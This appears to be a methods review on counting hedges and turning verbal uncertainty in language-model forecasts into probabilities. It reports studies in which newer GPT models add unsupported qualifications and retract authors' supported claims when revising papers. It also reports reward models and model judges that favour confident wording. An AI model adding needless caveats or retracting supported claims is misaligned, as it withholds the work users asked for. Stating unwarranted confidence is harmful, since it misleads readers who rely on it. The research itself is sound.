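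A judge can agree closely with people and still not be valid, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 again shows. Its scores for the original papers were closer to the human average than an individual human reviewer's were (0.88 against 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match), but it had the strongest bias towards confident wording of the six reviewers. Researchers who validated the judge only by comparing it with people on ordinary texts would have chosen it.

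In a study of forecasts, asking a judge how good, specific or accurate a forecast is carries more risk than asking it to find hedges. Anyone who uses a judge for such questions can repeat the peer-review experiment on a small scale by changing "It is possible that a serious accident will occur" to "A serious accident will occur". This should raise the judge's estimate of the probability that the sentence expresses. It should not change the judge's labels for whether the event is welcome, whether the sentence names a date, or, once the facts are known, whether the accident happened. If those labels change, the judge should be given the claims without their hedges for those questions.

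## Counting hedges and boosters

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count the words in a text that appear on a fixed list. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores how each word is used in the sentence. Trained detectors and language models can use the context, but they take more compute and make errors of their own.

### Fixed word lists

Many researchers start from a list that Hyland compiled for academic prose. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, print a version with almost a hundred entries, including "may", "perhaps", "about", "would" and "in my opinion". Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, applied a shorter list of 57 hedges and a list of 41 boosters to 14,262 papers from a large conference on how people use computers.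 Psychologists often use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program that reports the share of a text's words that are in its "tentative" category. The category includes "maybe" and "perhaps" but also common words such as "if" and "or", so a conditional forecast scores as tentative.

To apply the 57-item list, a program converts the text to lower case, splits it into words, checks each word against the list and divides the number of matches by the number of words. In the sample passage about AI in 2030, it finds four hedges in 37 words ("could", "likely", "possible" and "probably"), or 10.8 per 100 words. It misses "considerable uncertainty remains" because the list contains "uncertain" but not "uncertainty". Hyland's list gives the same four matches, has the same gap and matches no boosters.

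The word count also depends on whether numerals count as words. Kosch and colleagues exclude them, which leaves "2030" out of the count and raises the density to 11.1. The difference is small here but larger in forecasts with many dates and percentages.

Precision and recall measure how accurate such a count is. Precision is the share of matches that are hedges, and recall is the share of hedges that the count finds. If a careful reader accepts all four matches and finds one hedge that the count missed, "considerable uncertainty remains", precision is 100% and recall is 80%. If the reader then decides that "could" refers to what AI will be able to do and is not a hedge, both fall to 75%.

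Lists also differ. Hyland's includes "would" and "unlikely", which the 57-item list omits. With the shorter list, "A recession is likely" therefore contains a hedge but "A recession is unlikely" does not, so a writer who expects fewer things to happen will seem to hedge less. Kosch and colleagues count "believe" as a hedge, while Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, count it as a booster, along with "think". Liu and colleagues took their hedges and boosters from different sources, and "largely" is on both lists, so each use adds to both totals.

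A researcher can reduce these problems by building the list from the texts under study. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) read answers from nine models, wrote search patterns for the markers they saw, and checked 100 matches by hand. They repeated this six times, until more than 90% of the matches were right, and ended with 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners. They warn that other researchers may need to adapt the patterns to new material. Models' phrasing changes over time, so a list built from 2023 answers may miss phrases that a 2026 model uses often.

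### Where word counts go wrong

In forecasts about technology, "could" is the hardest word to classify, because it may refer to ability or to chance. One test is to replace it with "will be able to" and then with "may", and see which keeps the meaning. Both fit the sample passage. When the context doesn't show which meaning is intended, it is best to report the density with and without "could", here 10.8 and 8.1 per 100 words. Including "could" changes the count more for some writers than for others. In Jiang and Hyland's data, it makes up 20% of the hedges in ChatGPT's essays and 14% in students' essays.

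The program also counts the month of May as a hedge. It converts all text to lower case, so "The law takes effect in May 2027" matches the entry "may" in the 57-item list. This hardly matters in research papers, but forecasts contain many dates. Other entries also match phrases that aren't hedges, such as "around the world", "rather than" and "as soon as possible".

Negation can reverse the meaning of a marker. "It is not possible for the bill to pass this year" contains "possible" but expresses near certainty, and "there is no doubt" contains "doubt", which is on Hyland's list. Negated boosters can likewise be counted as confidence when they express caution. In an example from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra revised a paragraph about summaries of scientific papers and wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of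 simplification". The original paragraph had concluded that one set of summaries did simplify more, so the revision withdrew that claim. The new sentence contains no hedge from the 57-item list, but "establish" is on the matching list of boosters, so the retraction is counted as an expression of confidence.

A hedge in a quotation or reported speech may express someone else's doubt. In "Critics said the technology might never work, and they were wrong", "might" expresses the critics' doubt. Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that their method still counts such hedges. A study of forecasts can label hedges in quotations and reported speech separately, and exclude them when calculating the hedge density of the writer's own claims.

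Lists of boosters may be less reliable than lists of hedges. The one that Liu and colleagues used contains "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well", so the "right" in "that's right" counts as a booster. They used a second list for maximizers, words such as "completely" that mark the end of a scale. By these lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used fewer boosters than people but more maximizers, so someone who counted only boosters would have concluded that the model was more restrained. Neither printed list includes "definitely", although Claude uses it repeatedly in the sample chats they published.

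### Trained detectors

To train a detector, annotators first mark the words that express uncertainty, called cues, and the part of the sentence that each cue affects, called its scope. The detector learns which words and contexts go with these labels, then uses those patterns to label new sentences.

Liao and colleagues point to two early resources for this work. BioScope, from 2008, is a collection of biomedical texts with labels for negation, uncertainty and the scope of each. The CoNLL-2010 shared task was a competition in which entrants worked on two problems, finding uncertain sentences and finding the scope of the hedges in them. Choi and colleagues applied its rules to the debate over modified crops.

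Scope matters in forecasts because one sentence often contains several predictions. In "Regulators may delay the launch, but the company will sell 10,000 cars by 2028," a word count finds one hedge, while a detector that works correctly links "may" to the delay and treats the sales forecast as unhedged. The detector can also learn to ignore "could" when it means ability, if the annotators labelled enough such cases.

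Labelling takes the most work because it requires trained people and a detailed guide. After that, running the detector on large amounts of text takes little effort. The detector works best on text like its training data, so one trained on biology papers is likely to be less accurate on forecasts about central banks. If it limits each hedge's scope to a single sentence, it also can't capture a disclaimer such as "considerable uncertainty remains" when it applies to the whole passage. A researcher needs to test a detector built for another field on a few hundred labelled sentences from forecasts before relying on it.

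### Extraction by a language model

A researcher using a language model describes the task in a prompt instead of collecting training examples. The model can recognise "uncertainty remains" as a hedge even if the phrase isn't on a list, and it can account for negation. One 2026 prompt for extracting epistemic markers reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0.

The wording of the prompt determines what the numbers measure. Thelwall (2026) gave whole journal articles to GPT-OSS 120B, a model that runs on the user's own computers, in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* The prompt asked whether the article used hedges, whether it used boosters, and how strong its claims were on a scale from 1 to 10. In most of the eight journals, nearly every article contained hedges, so the first question hardly distinguished one article from another.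 A yes-or-no question about hedges would hardly distinguish between long forecasts either.

Claim strength scores were lowest in the humanities and social sciences and highest in mathematical and technical subjects. This may reflect how the authors wrote, but Thelwall warns that the model may have used the topic as a cue. A model that scores forecasts could similarly rate a prediction about the weather as firmer than an identically worded one about AI. Thelwall didn't compare the scores with human judgements, because the question was how a language model reads the articles. Measuring how the text reads to people would require that comparison.

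It is safer to prompt the model with the checked list of predictions and have it copy out every hedge that affects each one, labeling the hedges by type. A program can then confirm that the copied words occur in the text, which catches invented hedges but not missed ones.

To test whether a coder misses hedges, a researcher can plant sentences of a known type. Liao and colleagues had one model write 441 of these sentences, inserted each at a random place in a paragraph, and had a second model code the paragraphs. The coder flagged 97% of the planted qualifications that had no support in the source, and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and supported limitations. But it was right only 31% of the time when it had to say whether a sentence withdrew a claim that the authors had made or denied one that they had never made.

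Planted sentences are probably clearer than natural ones, so the 97% is likely an overestimate. On the real rewrites, a second model agreed with the coder on 97.2% of sentences, but kappa was only 0.66 because unsupported qualifications are rare.

Running a model on every text takes money or computing time, and a hosted model may change during the study. A word list is nearly free, so it makes sense to run both and read the sentences where they disagree. Those sentences will include most of the uses of "could", negations and unlisted phrases that need a human decision.

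### Hedges per prediction

Hedge density depends on the whole text, including the parts that make no predictions. If someone added 63 words of unhedged background to the sample passage, such as a history of programming languages, the density would fall from 10.8 to 4.0 hedges per 100 words, even though the predictions would be unchanged and all still hedged.

Dividing by the number of predictions avoids this. The sample passage has four predictions and four listed hedges, or 1.0 per prediction. But the average doesn't show how the hedges are distributed. A writer who states three predictions without hedging and adds "It is possible that prices might perhaps fall somewhat" also averages 1.0, but has hedged only one of the four. A report should therefore include the share of predictions with at least one hedge, as well as the average number per prediction and the density. General disclaimers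 should be counted separately, because readers can't tell from them which prediction is doubtful.

Readers treat a prediction without a hedge much like a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of a model's answer and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" about 90% of the time, nearly as often as on those with openings that expressed certainty. When the opening contained a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Removing one "probably" can therefore affect readers much more than its share of the word count suggests.

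### What counts have found in model text

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made the first large count and found very little hedging. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts. When the prompt did not ask for confidence or reasoning, at most 5% of answers contained any epistemic marker. Across the other prompts, 20% of answers had strengtheners and 14% had weakeners. Only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct.

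Zhou and colleagues traced part of this to training on human preferences, in which people choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the preference data they examined, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. The gap is small, but a reward model trained on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. The people in the data did not favour expressions of certainty either, so the bias was against doubt. These models are now old, and short quiz answers leave little room for hedging, so the results do not describe the forecasts of current models.

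Later comparisons with human writing also found that models hedged less. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting, the lottery and Britain's relations with the European Union. They searched for Hyland's markers and then read every match, discarding cases such as "may" used to give permission. *Rhetorical distinctions*, an earlier comparison by Jiang and Hyland (2025), also found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in students'. It used the same kind of essay, so it adds little independent evidence.

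The size of the difference depends heavily on the word "would", which accounts for 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges but only 18 of GPT-4's 543. Students writing about a ban on boxing discuss what would happen if it came in, and this use of "would" reflects grammar as much as doubt. The table gives the rates per 100 words, both with "would" and recalculated without it.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Students | Students ÷ GPT-4 |
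|---|---|---|---|
| All hedges | 0.75 | 2.13 | 2.8 |
| Hedges without "would" | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.9 |
| Boosters | 0.30 | 0.99 | 3.2 |

The students still hedged nearly twice as much, but the gap would have been much smaller with the 57-item list, which lacks "would". GPT-4's most frequent hedge, "often", made up 23% of its total. The word limits how frequently something happens and need not express doubt that it happens. GPT-4 also used fewer boosters, so its essays consisted largely of plain statements. The prompt asked for "a persuasive writing style", which may have discouraged hedging.

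Liu and colleagues had people take a quiz with two possible answers to each question while a partner tried to steer them towards one by text chat. The partner was either a person who earned money for succeeding or a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up). Relative to message length, the human persuaders used words from Hyland's list about 40% more often than the models.

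This result is weak evidence of how models hedge by default, because the models were instructed to persuade, to be concise and never to add disclaimers, and on the trivia questions they had the correct answer. The comparison also depends heavily on whether hedges are counted per word or per chat. In an average chat, Claude wrote about 70 words and the human persuaders about 14. If people used 40% more hedges per word, Claude still used roughly three and a half times as many per chat. A reader who notices the number of hedges rather than their density could reasonably think the model hedges more.

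Kosch and colleagues found that the hedge density of published conference papers barely changed, with a median of 0.96 hedges per 100 words in 2021–2023 and 0.98 in 2024–2026. Several other features of style changed more than at any earlier time in the conference's history, and boosters rose from 0.43 to 0.49. Widespread use of models might have shifted hedge density if models had a strong general tendency to hedge more or less than researchers. But authors edit model output, and the study does not identify which papers were written with a model's help, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

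### Defensive writing in newer models

The most recent GPT models show the clearest evidence of added caution. Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release. They asked twelve models to revise each paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review. The models received only the paragraph and a sentence about where it came from.

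The study separates caution that the source material supports from caution that the model adds. The coder compares each sentence with the material the writer had. A sentence such as "the method is slower on long texts" is a grounded limitation if the source reports the slowness and an ungrounded qualification if it does not. Sentences that say what the results do not prove, or that restrict a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them, also count as ungrounded. The measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, so it cannot be compared with a density of hedge words.

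In paragraphs that analysed results, the original authors and GPT-4o both used 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5 used 0.08, GPT-5.5 used 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra used 1.30. According to the coder, GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims across all the paragraphs, while no other model retracted more than 1%.

The number of qualifications added depended heavily on the prompt. When asked only to polish the paragraph, even GPT-6 Astra added almost none. It added many when asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Asking it to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect. In another experiment, each model either polished the paragraph or wrote a critical review of it and then revised the paragraph in response.

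| Model | Qualifications per 100 words after polishing | After one self-review | Claims retracted after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07 | 1.42 | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.04 | 1.87 | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 1.2% |

Some increase was inevitable, because the model had to respond to the criticisms and the coder treated any doubt from the review as ungrounded. The difference in retractions between the three models is more informative, since all three went through the same procedure.

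A qualification without support in its own paragraph may still be right, because the evidence may be elsewhere in the paper. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged what GPT-6 Astra had done to 58 claims when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. They agreed that it had changed 48 of the claims, and both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They judged all 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted to be warranted, and all 4 changes to claims that both considered supported to be unnecessary, so the model was often correcting real exaggeration. The students also classed far fewer changes as retractions than the coder had, so the retraction rates are more useful for comparing models than as exact figures.

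The added qualifications did less well. The two students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification was true but added nothing new for a careful reader, often because the original had already limited the claim.

Model judges nevertheless rewarded these additions. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifying parts from 144 rewrites, two model reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. This seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found. The kind of hedge may explain the difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues added words like "may" to existing claims, while the qualifications Liao and colleagues removed named a missing test or a limit on the conclusion, which a reviewer may take as a sign of rigour. Shortening the text could also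 explain part of the drop, since scores fell further when more words were removed. Either way, a single total for hedging would combine two kinds of caution that judges may treat in opposite ways.

A researcher can adapt the same method to forecasts by giving the model a fact sheet, asking for a forecast, and checking whether each doubt is based on the sheet. The label "ungrounded" needs more care here, because a forecast can fail for reasons the sheet doesn't list. "A war could disrupt supply" may be a sensible warning even if the sheet never mentions war, but it becomes redundant when the model attaches it to every forecast about trade.

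### Do chat models hedge too much?

Many users think chat models hedge constantly, but the counts found less hedging in text by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than in human text. Genre explains part of the conflict. The human text came from students arguing about a ban and people chatting about a quiz, which are both unlike forecasting inflation, and the models in both comparisons had instructions to be persuasive. A more natural comparison for model forecasts is with forecasts by skilled humans. The experiments on prompts provide the strongest evidence that the task matters, because the same model added almost no qualifications to a paragraph in one condition and many in another.

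Hedging also varies by model generation. Liao and colleagues gave every model the same paragraphs and the same request, so genre can't explain why GPT-6 Astra added so much more hedging than GPT-4o. Unlike GPT-4o, the newer GPT models ran with high reasoning effort, but GPT-5.1 had the same setting as GPT-6 Astra and added very little. Claude and DeepSeek did not show the same rise, so the complaint doesn't apply to all chat models. The cause of the rise is unclear. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still penalised hedged answers, so a general reward for hedging during training is not an obvious explanation.

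A hedge count and a reader's impression of the same text may differ because of the kind of hedge used. Word lists miss disclaimers such as "uncertainty remains" and sentences about what the evidence does not establish. These take up whole clauses, and four readers in Liao and colleagues' study found paragraphs with many of them harder to read. They rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the polished versions. Repeating a limitation probably adds to the irritation, since the reader learns nothing new.

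None of these experiments counted hedges in ordinary forecasts by a current model. Researchers could do this by giving each model the same questions under two prompts, one requesting only a forecast and the other adding an instruction to make sure every claim is accurate. If the second prompt adds hedges to all predictions equally, the model is probably responding to the instruction. If it adds them mainly to the predictions on which repeated samples disagree, the extra hedges carry information about the model's confidence.

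## Turning wording into probabilities

A count of hedges shows how often a writer weakened a claim, but not by how much. "Almost certainly" and "possibly" each count once, although most readers would assign them very different probabilities. To compare a verbal forecast with the outcome, a researcher has to turn the wording into a number. The best-known early attempt came from intelligence work.

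### Kent's scale and how people read it

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but officials at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

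In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed fixed meanings for "words of estimative probability." "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take 12, "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10, "probably not" 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5. Such a scale works if writers and readers both use it. People who read a chatbot's forecast have no such scale, so their ordinary understanding of its words matters more.

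On average, people's understanding of these phrases is fairly stable. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) cites a survey of 123 people, recruited through social media, whose readings of 17 phrases were largely in line with Kent's. Individual readings vary much more. The average reading of "likely" was 72% in a 1967 experiment, while the middle half of the answers in a 1982 study ran from 55% to 85%.

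*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) measured this disagreement with 94 people in the United States and 14 phrases. Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and chose how probable Maria thought it was, in steps of five percentage points. They couldn't know whether the boss had two pets, so their own knowledge was unlikely to affect their answers. On average, the most common answer for a phrase accounted for only 27.6% of its ratings. A typical person's average rating of a phrase differed from the group's average by 8.9 percentage points.

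Belem and colleagues cite research showing that people read the same phrase differently depending on how serious an event is and how often such events happen. The same reader may therefore take "likely" to mean one probability for rain and another for a war.

The probabilities readers assign to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", add up to less than the 100% expected of exact opposites. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* uses averages that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of human readers. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and those for "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84%. Saying that a project is unlikely to fail may therefore sound more confident than saying it is likely to succeed.

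### Looking up each phrase

The easiest way to get a text-implied probability is to look up each phrase in a table of average human ratings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases from three experiments and a meta-analysis, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The studies had recorded their results differently, so they converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept averages as they were, used the midpoint where a study reported an interquartile range, and rescaled ratings from 1 to 7. In the table, "unlikely" has a value of 0.198, "possible" 0.464, "likely" 0.655 and "almost certain" 0.92.

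Combining studies in this way produced some odd values. "Absolutely certain" (0.92) is lower than "certain" (0.962), and "quite probable" (0.60) is lower than "probable" (0.682), perhaps because different people rated the two phrases in each pair on different scales. "Likely" has 2,227 ratings, but "reasonable chance" has only 27. The table also reproduces the asymmetry between opposites. A forecast that calls failure "unlikely" (0.198) implies a 0.80 probability of success, whereas one that calls success "likely" implies 0.655.

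When an answer contains several markers, Duan and colleagues average their values:

text-implied probability = (1/N) × Σ (table value of each marker)

Here N is the number of markers. The rule follows earlier research in which people who heard several probability words in one statement tended to settle on a middle value. In "I think a recession is likely", the researcher can match the opening to either "think" (0.49) or "I think it's" (0.63) in the table, which makes the average 0.57 or 0.64. The rule gives no value for "A recession will come", which contains no marker. The researcher can ask people to rate such plain statements or report them separately, but leaving them out would discard some of the most confident forecasts.

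The sample passage about AI in 2030 uses "could" and "probably", which aren't in the table, so they need the nearest entries, "could be" and "probable".

| Prediction | Marker in the text | Table value |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of software engineering by 2030 | "could" | 0.47 |
| AI causes job losses in some regions | "likely" | 0.655 |
| A serious accident involving AI occurs | "possible" | 0.464 |
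| Humanity flourishes, given thoughtful governance | "probably" | 0.682 |

The first value applies only if "could" expresses a chance and not an ability. The last value is a conditional probability, so it doesn't apply if governance is careless.

The disclaimer "considerable uncertainty remains" is harder to handle. Its nearest entry is "uncertain", at 0.356. Averaging this with "could" lowers the first prediction from 0.47 to 0.41, and if the disclaimer covers the whole passage, "likely" drops from 0.655 to 0.51. But doubt about an event does not always mean it is less probable. A reader who had given the event a 5% chance might raise that estimate after learning that experts are uncertain. Recording general disclaimers separately is safer than averaging them in.

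### Why averaging across claims fails

A program that applies the averaging rule to the whole passage finds five markers and returns 0.53, or 0.57 if it leaves out the disclaimer. Neither number is the probability of any one prediction, or of the whole forecast being right. If "the forecast is right" means that all four predictions come true, and they are independent, its probability is the product of their four values, about 0.10.

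Averaging the probabilities in a text can also make confident and noncommittal forecasts look the same. Suppose one writer calls a rate cut "almost certain" (0.92) and a default "almost impossible" (0.08), while another calls each a "tossup" (0.50). Both texts average 0.50. If the cut happens and the default does not, the first writer's separate forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.0064 and the second's have 0.25. Scoring the average of 0.50 against both outcomes would give each writer 0.25 and hide the first writer's greater accuracy.

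The average probability across separate predictions is valid only as an estimate of the share that will come true. It must exclude disclaimers and conditional predictions whose condition never holds, and it cannot show which predictions were doubtful.

The same problem can arise within a single sentence. In one failure that Duan and colleagues describe, a model answered a medical question incorrectly. It was "fairly confident" that a patient had pernicious anaemia with wasting of the stomach lining, and added that an autoimmune reaction was "most likely" the cause. Duan and colleagues treat both phrases as confidence in one answer, and the values their table assigns to them average about 0.81. But the first phrase applies to the diagnosis and the second to its cause. Averaging is reasonable only when all the markers apply to the same claim.

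### A distribution instead of one number

Assigning a single probability to a phrase hides disagreement between readers. Suppose half of readers take "possible" to mean 5% and the other half 50%. The average is 27.5%, which nobody has in mind. Keeping the whole distribution of ratings, as Belem and colleagues did for their 14 phrases, avoids this.

The disagreement also affects the Brier score. For a given outcome o, the average score of the readers is

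average reader's Brier score = (mean reading − o)² + variance of the readings

If the "possible" event happens, scoring the mean reading gives 0.53, while scoring the two groups of readers separately gives an average of 0.58. The difference of 0.05 is the variance of the readings. Scoring only the mean therefore makes an ambiguous phrase look better than it is for its readers.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* summarises the readings of a phrase with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that needs only two numbers, α and β:

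mean = α ÷ (α + β)

concentration = α + β

The higher the concentration, the more closely readers agree. A phrase with a mean of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.10 if its concentration is 20, and 0.20 if its concentration is 4.

To get these numbers, the researchers collected hedges from three commercial models and had another model insert each hedge into statements that nobody could verify. Several model judges then each rated every sentence three times for the confidence it conveyed, and the researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the ratings of each hedge. This method covers many phrases with little effort, but it measures the spread across model judges rather than human readers. Belem and colleagues found that models' readings of a phrase tend to vary less than people's, so these distributions may be too narrow. A Beta distribution also cannot have one peak near zero and another near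 50%, as the distribution for "possible" does, so a histogram of human ratings represents such a word more accurately.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* also proposes a score that uses both numbers. It treats the readings as a prior belief, updates them with the outcome, and multiplies the size of the change by the concentration:

faithfulness divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

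The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In one comparison, wrong answers that readers agreed sounded confident (mean 0.81, concentration 25.8) scored 2.93, while wrong answers that readers disagreed about (mean 0.66, concentration 1.0) scored 0.49. A text that misleads all its readers in the same way therefore scores worse than one that leaves them divided. The score has no upper limit, so it is useful for comparing texts but not for judging one by itself.

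### Scoring whole sentences

Tables handle only the phrases they list. A trained scorer takes a whole sentence or paragraph and returns one number, so it can respond to word order, negation and unlisted wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues trained models to score assertiveness, meaning how sure a text sounds. They drew their 800 training and test texts equally from newspaper comments, persuasive Reddit posts, a collection of arguments by people and language models, science writing, and a model's verdicts on political statements. Fourteen coders rated the texts, and a single coder's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average. The best scorer in the original experiments, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on these ratings, had less than half the mean squared error of earlier methods.

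The five sources did not include forecasts, so the more relevant test is how well a scorer does on a source missing from its training. On that test, the average error was 1.08 for the GPT-4o scorer, 0.87 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model added later, and 1.71 for an older scorer built for science and news. These errors are on a standardised scale, so they do not translate into percentage points.

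Ghafouri and colleagues then asked 467 people to rate explanations that GPT models had written in less assertive, ordinary and more assertive versions. Overall, the scorer's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.55 or 0.59 (the paper gives both figures). Some of this agreement came from the deliberate contrast between versions. The correlation was 0.05 among the less assertive texts, compared with 0.40 among the ordinary ones and 0.37 among the more assertive ones. A scorer that can tell hedged texts from assertive ones may therefore be unable to rank the hedged texts, the ability that a study of cautious forecasts most needs.

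Assertiveness scores and probabilities also measure different things. "A recession will certainly not happen" is highly assertive, but it gives a recession a probability near zero. To convert the score, a researcher has to treat it as the probability of the claim the writer asserts ("no recession will happen"), then subtract it from 1 if the question is about a recession. "A recession is unlikely" is still hard to convert, because raters may disagree about whether it is a weak claim or a firm claim about a low probability.

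In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer better suited to this task, which they call a mapper. Four models answered 200 factual questions in wording that ranged from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Paid raters then scored the confidence of 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100, with five raters per answer. The mapper is a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, with one extra layer that outputs a single score. The error below is the mean squared error against average human ratings, and its square root gives a typical error in points.

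| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 50.68 | 7.1 |
| Mapper trained on the confidence levels that the models had been told to express | 85.19 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 with a direct prompt | 183.23 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 with an earlier prompt for scoring decisiveness | 278.39 | 16.7 |

The mapper also scored a full set of answers in 1.32 seconds on a local machine, while the direct prompt to GPT-5 took 678 seconds and cost 53 cents.

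The accuracy figures make the mapper look better than it is, however, because Tao and colleagues tested it on filtered ratings. For each confidence level, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 12,762 of 50,000. They then tested on the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. The filter removed careless ratings but also much of the genuine disagreement. Because the limits depended on the confidence level the model had been told to express, it also removed ratings from readers who understood a sentence differently from how it was meant. The typical error of 7 points therefore measures how well the mapper predicts a filtered consensus, and individual readers' ratings will differ from its predictions by more. Only 64 of the test answers came from the high-confidence level, so the test provides little evidence about bold claims.

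The training sentences were answers to factual questions, such as "I guess the answer is ...", not predictions. Before applying the mapper to forecasts, a researcher should collect human ratings for a few hundred forecast claims, keep the ratings that disagree, and check the mapper's error against those ratings.

### Asking readers for a forecast

All the methods so far score the wording of a claim. A more direct approach is to let people read the whole text and then ask them how probable the event is. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* builds its definition of calibration on this idea. A reader is a function f that takes a question x and a text z and returns a probability for each possible answer. One version of the definition requires that, whenever the reader's favourite answer has probability p, that answer is correct with probability p:

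Pr(favourite answer is correct | its probability is p) = p

Departures from this give a reader's ECE, which uses the same formula as ordinary ECE but takes its probabilities from the reader.

For each trivia question, the researchers asked a model to write a paragraph on its topic. A reader, either a person or another model, then saw the paragraph and the question and gave probabilities for the answers. The researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, so that their probabilities would reflect the text.

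The researchers also used readers' forecasts to train a model, the small Llama 2 7B. First they sampled many paragraphs on each topic, had another model merge them into one paragraph whose stated confidence reflected how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the results. Then they rewarded it according to what a simulated reader concluded:

reward = log(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

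The model's reward is −0.22 if a reader assigns 80% to the correct answer after reading its paragraph, and −2.30 if the reader assigns 10%. Human readers of paragraphs from the model trained with this reward were much better calibrated than readers of paragraphs from versions trained only to be factual, and just as accurate. The gain carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained on. Reader forecasts are therefore consistent enough to act as a training signal.

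For a forecast, the question might be "Will a serious accident involving AI occur before 2031?" The method captures everything in the text that affects a reader, including disclaimers, order, length and tone, without anyone having to list it. Its main drawback is that a low answer does not show which words caused it. People will also find it harder to ignore their own views on AI than on an obscure singer. A second group can therefore answer the question without reading the text, and the difference between the groups estimates the text's effect. Unlike a table of phrases and probabilities, this comparison can show that a text lowered readers' estimates slightly, as when people without the text say 60% and those who read "it is possible" say 55%.

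The probability readers give also depends on what they are asked. Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker believed, while *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* asked readers for their own forecasts based on the text. A reader who distrusts chatbots may answer 90% to the first question and 60% to the second. The first answer is closer to the probability the text implies, and the second to the text's practical effect.

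### Fitting the values to a model's answers

Human ratings show what a phrase means to people, but a model may use it differently. Duan and colleagues therefore developed VOCAL, a method that bases each phrase's value on how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, rather than on human ratings.

They first told models to include uncertainty phrases in their answers, and gave them a list to draw on. The models answered questions from six sets on mathematics, science, medicine, everyday physics and trivia. For each answer, VOCAL averages the values c of its phrases to get a confidence c̄. It then adjusts the values to make the following loss as small as possible, where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

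loss = average of [−z × log c̄ − (1 − z) × log(1 − c̄)]

If the phrases in an answer average 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong, so phrases that often accompany mistakes move down. Rare phrases have too few answers for a stable value. VOCAL therefore adds a penalty that pulls similar phrases together:

penalty = γ × Σ W × (difference between the two values)²

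W is the similarity of a pair of phrases, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. VOCAL measures similarity by the short sequences, apparently of three letters, that two phrases share. By that measure, "likely" closely resembles "unlikely" but does not resemble "probable" at all, so the penalty can bring the probabilities for opposite phrases closer together. A measure based on meaning would make more sense.

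Duan and colleagues fitted the values on 300 questions from each set and tested them on up to 1,000 others. They used AUROC to measure how well the phrases separated correct from wrong answers. The human table did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. With GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of school science questions, the table beat two common measures of internal confidence by about five points of AUROC.

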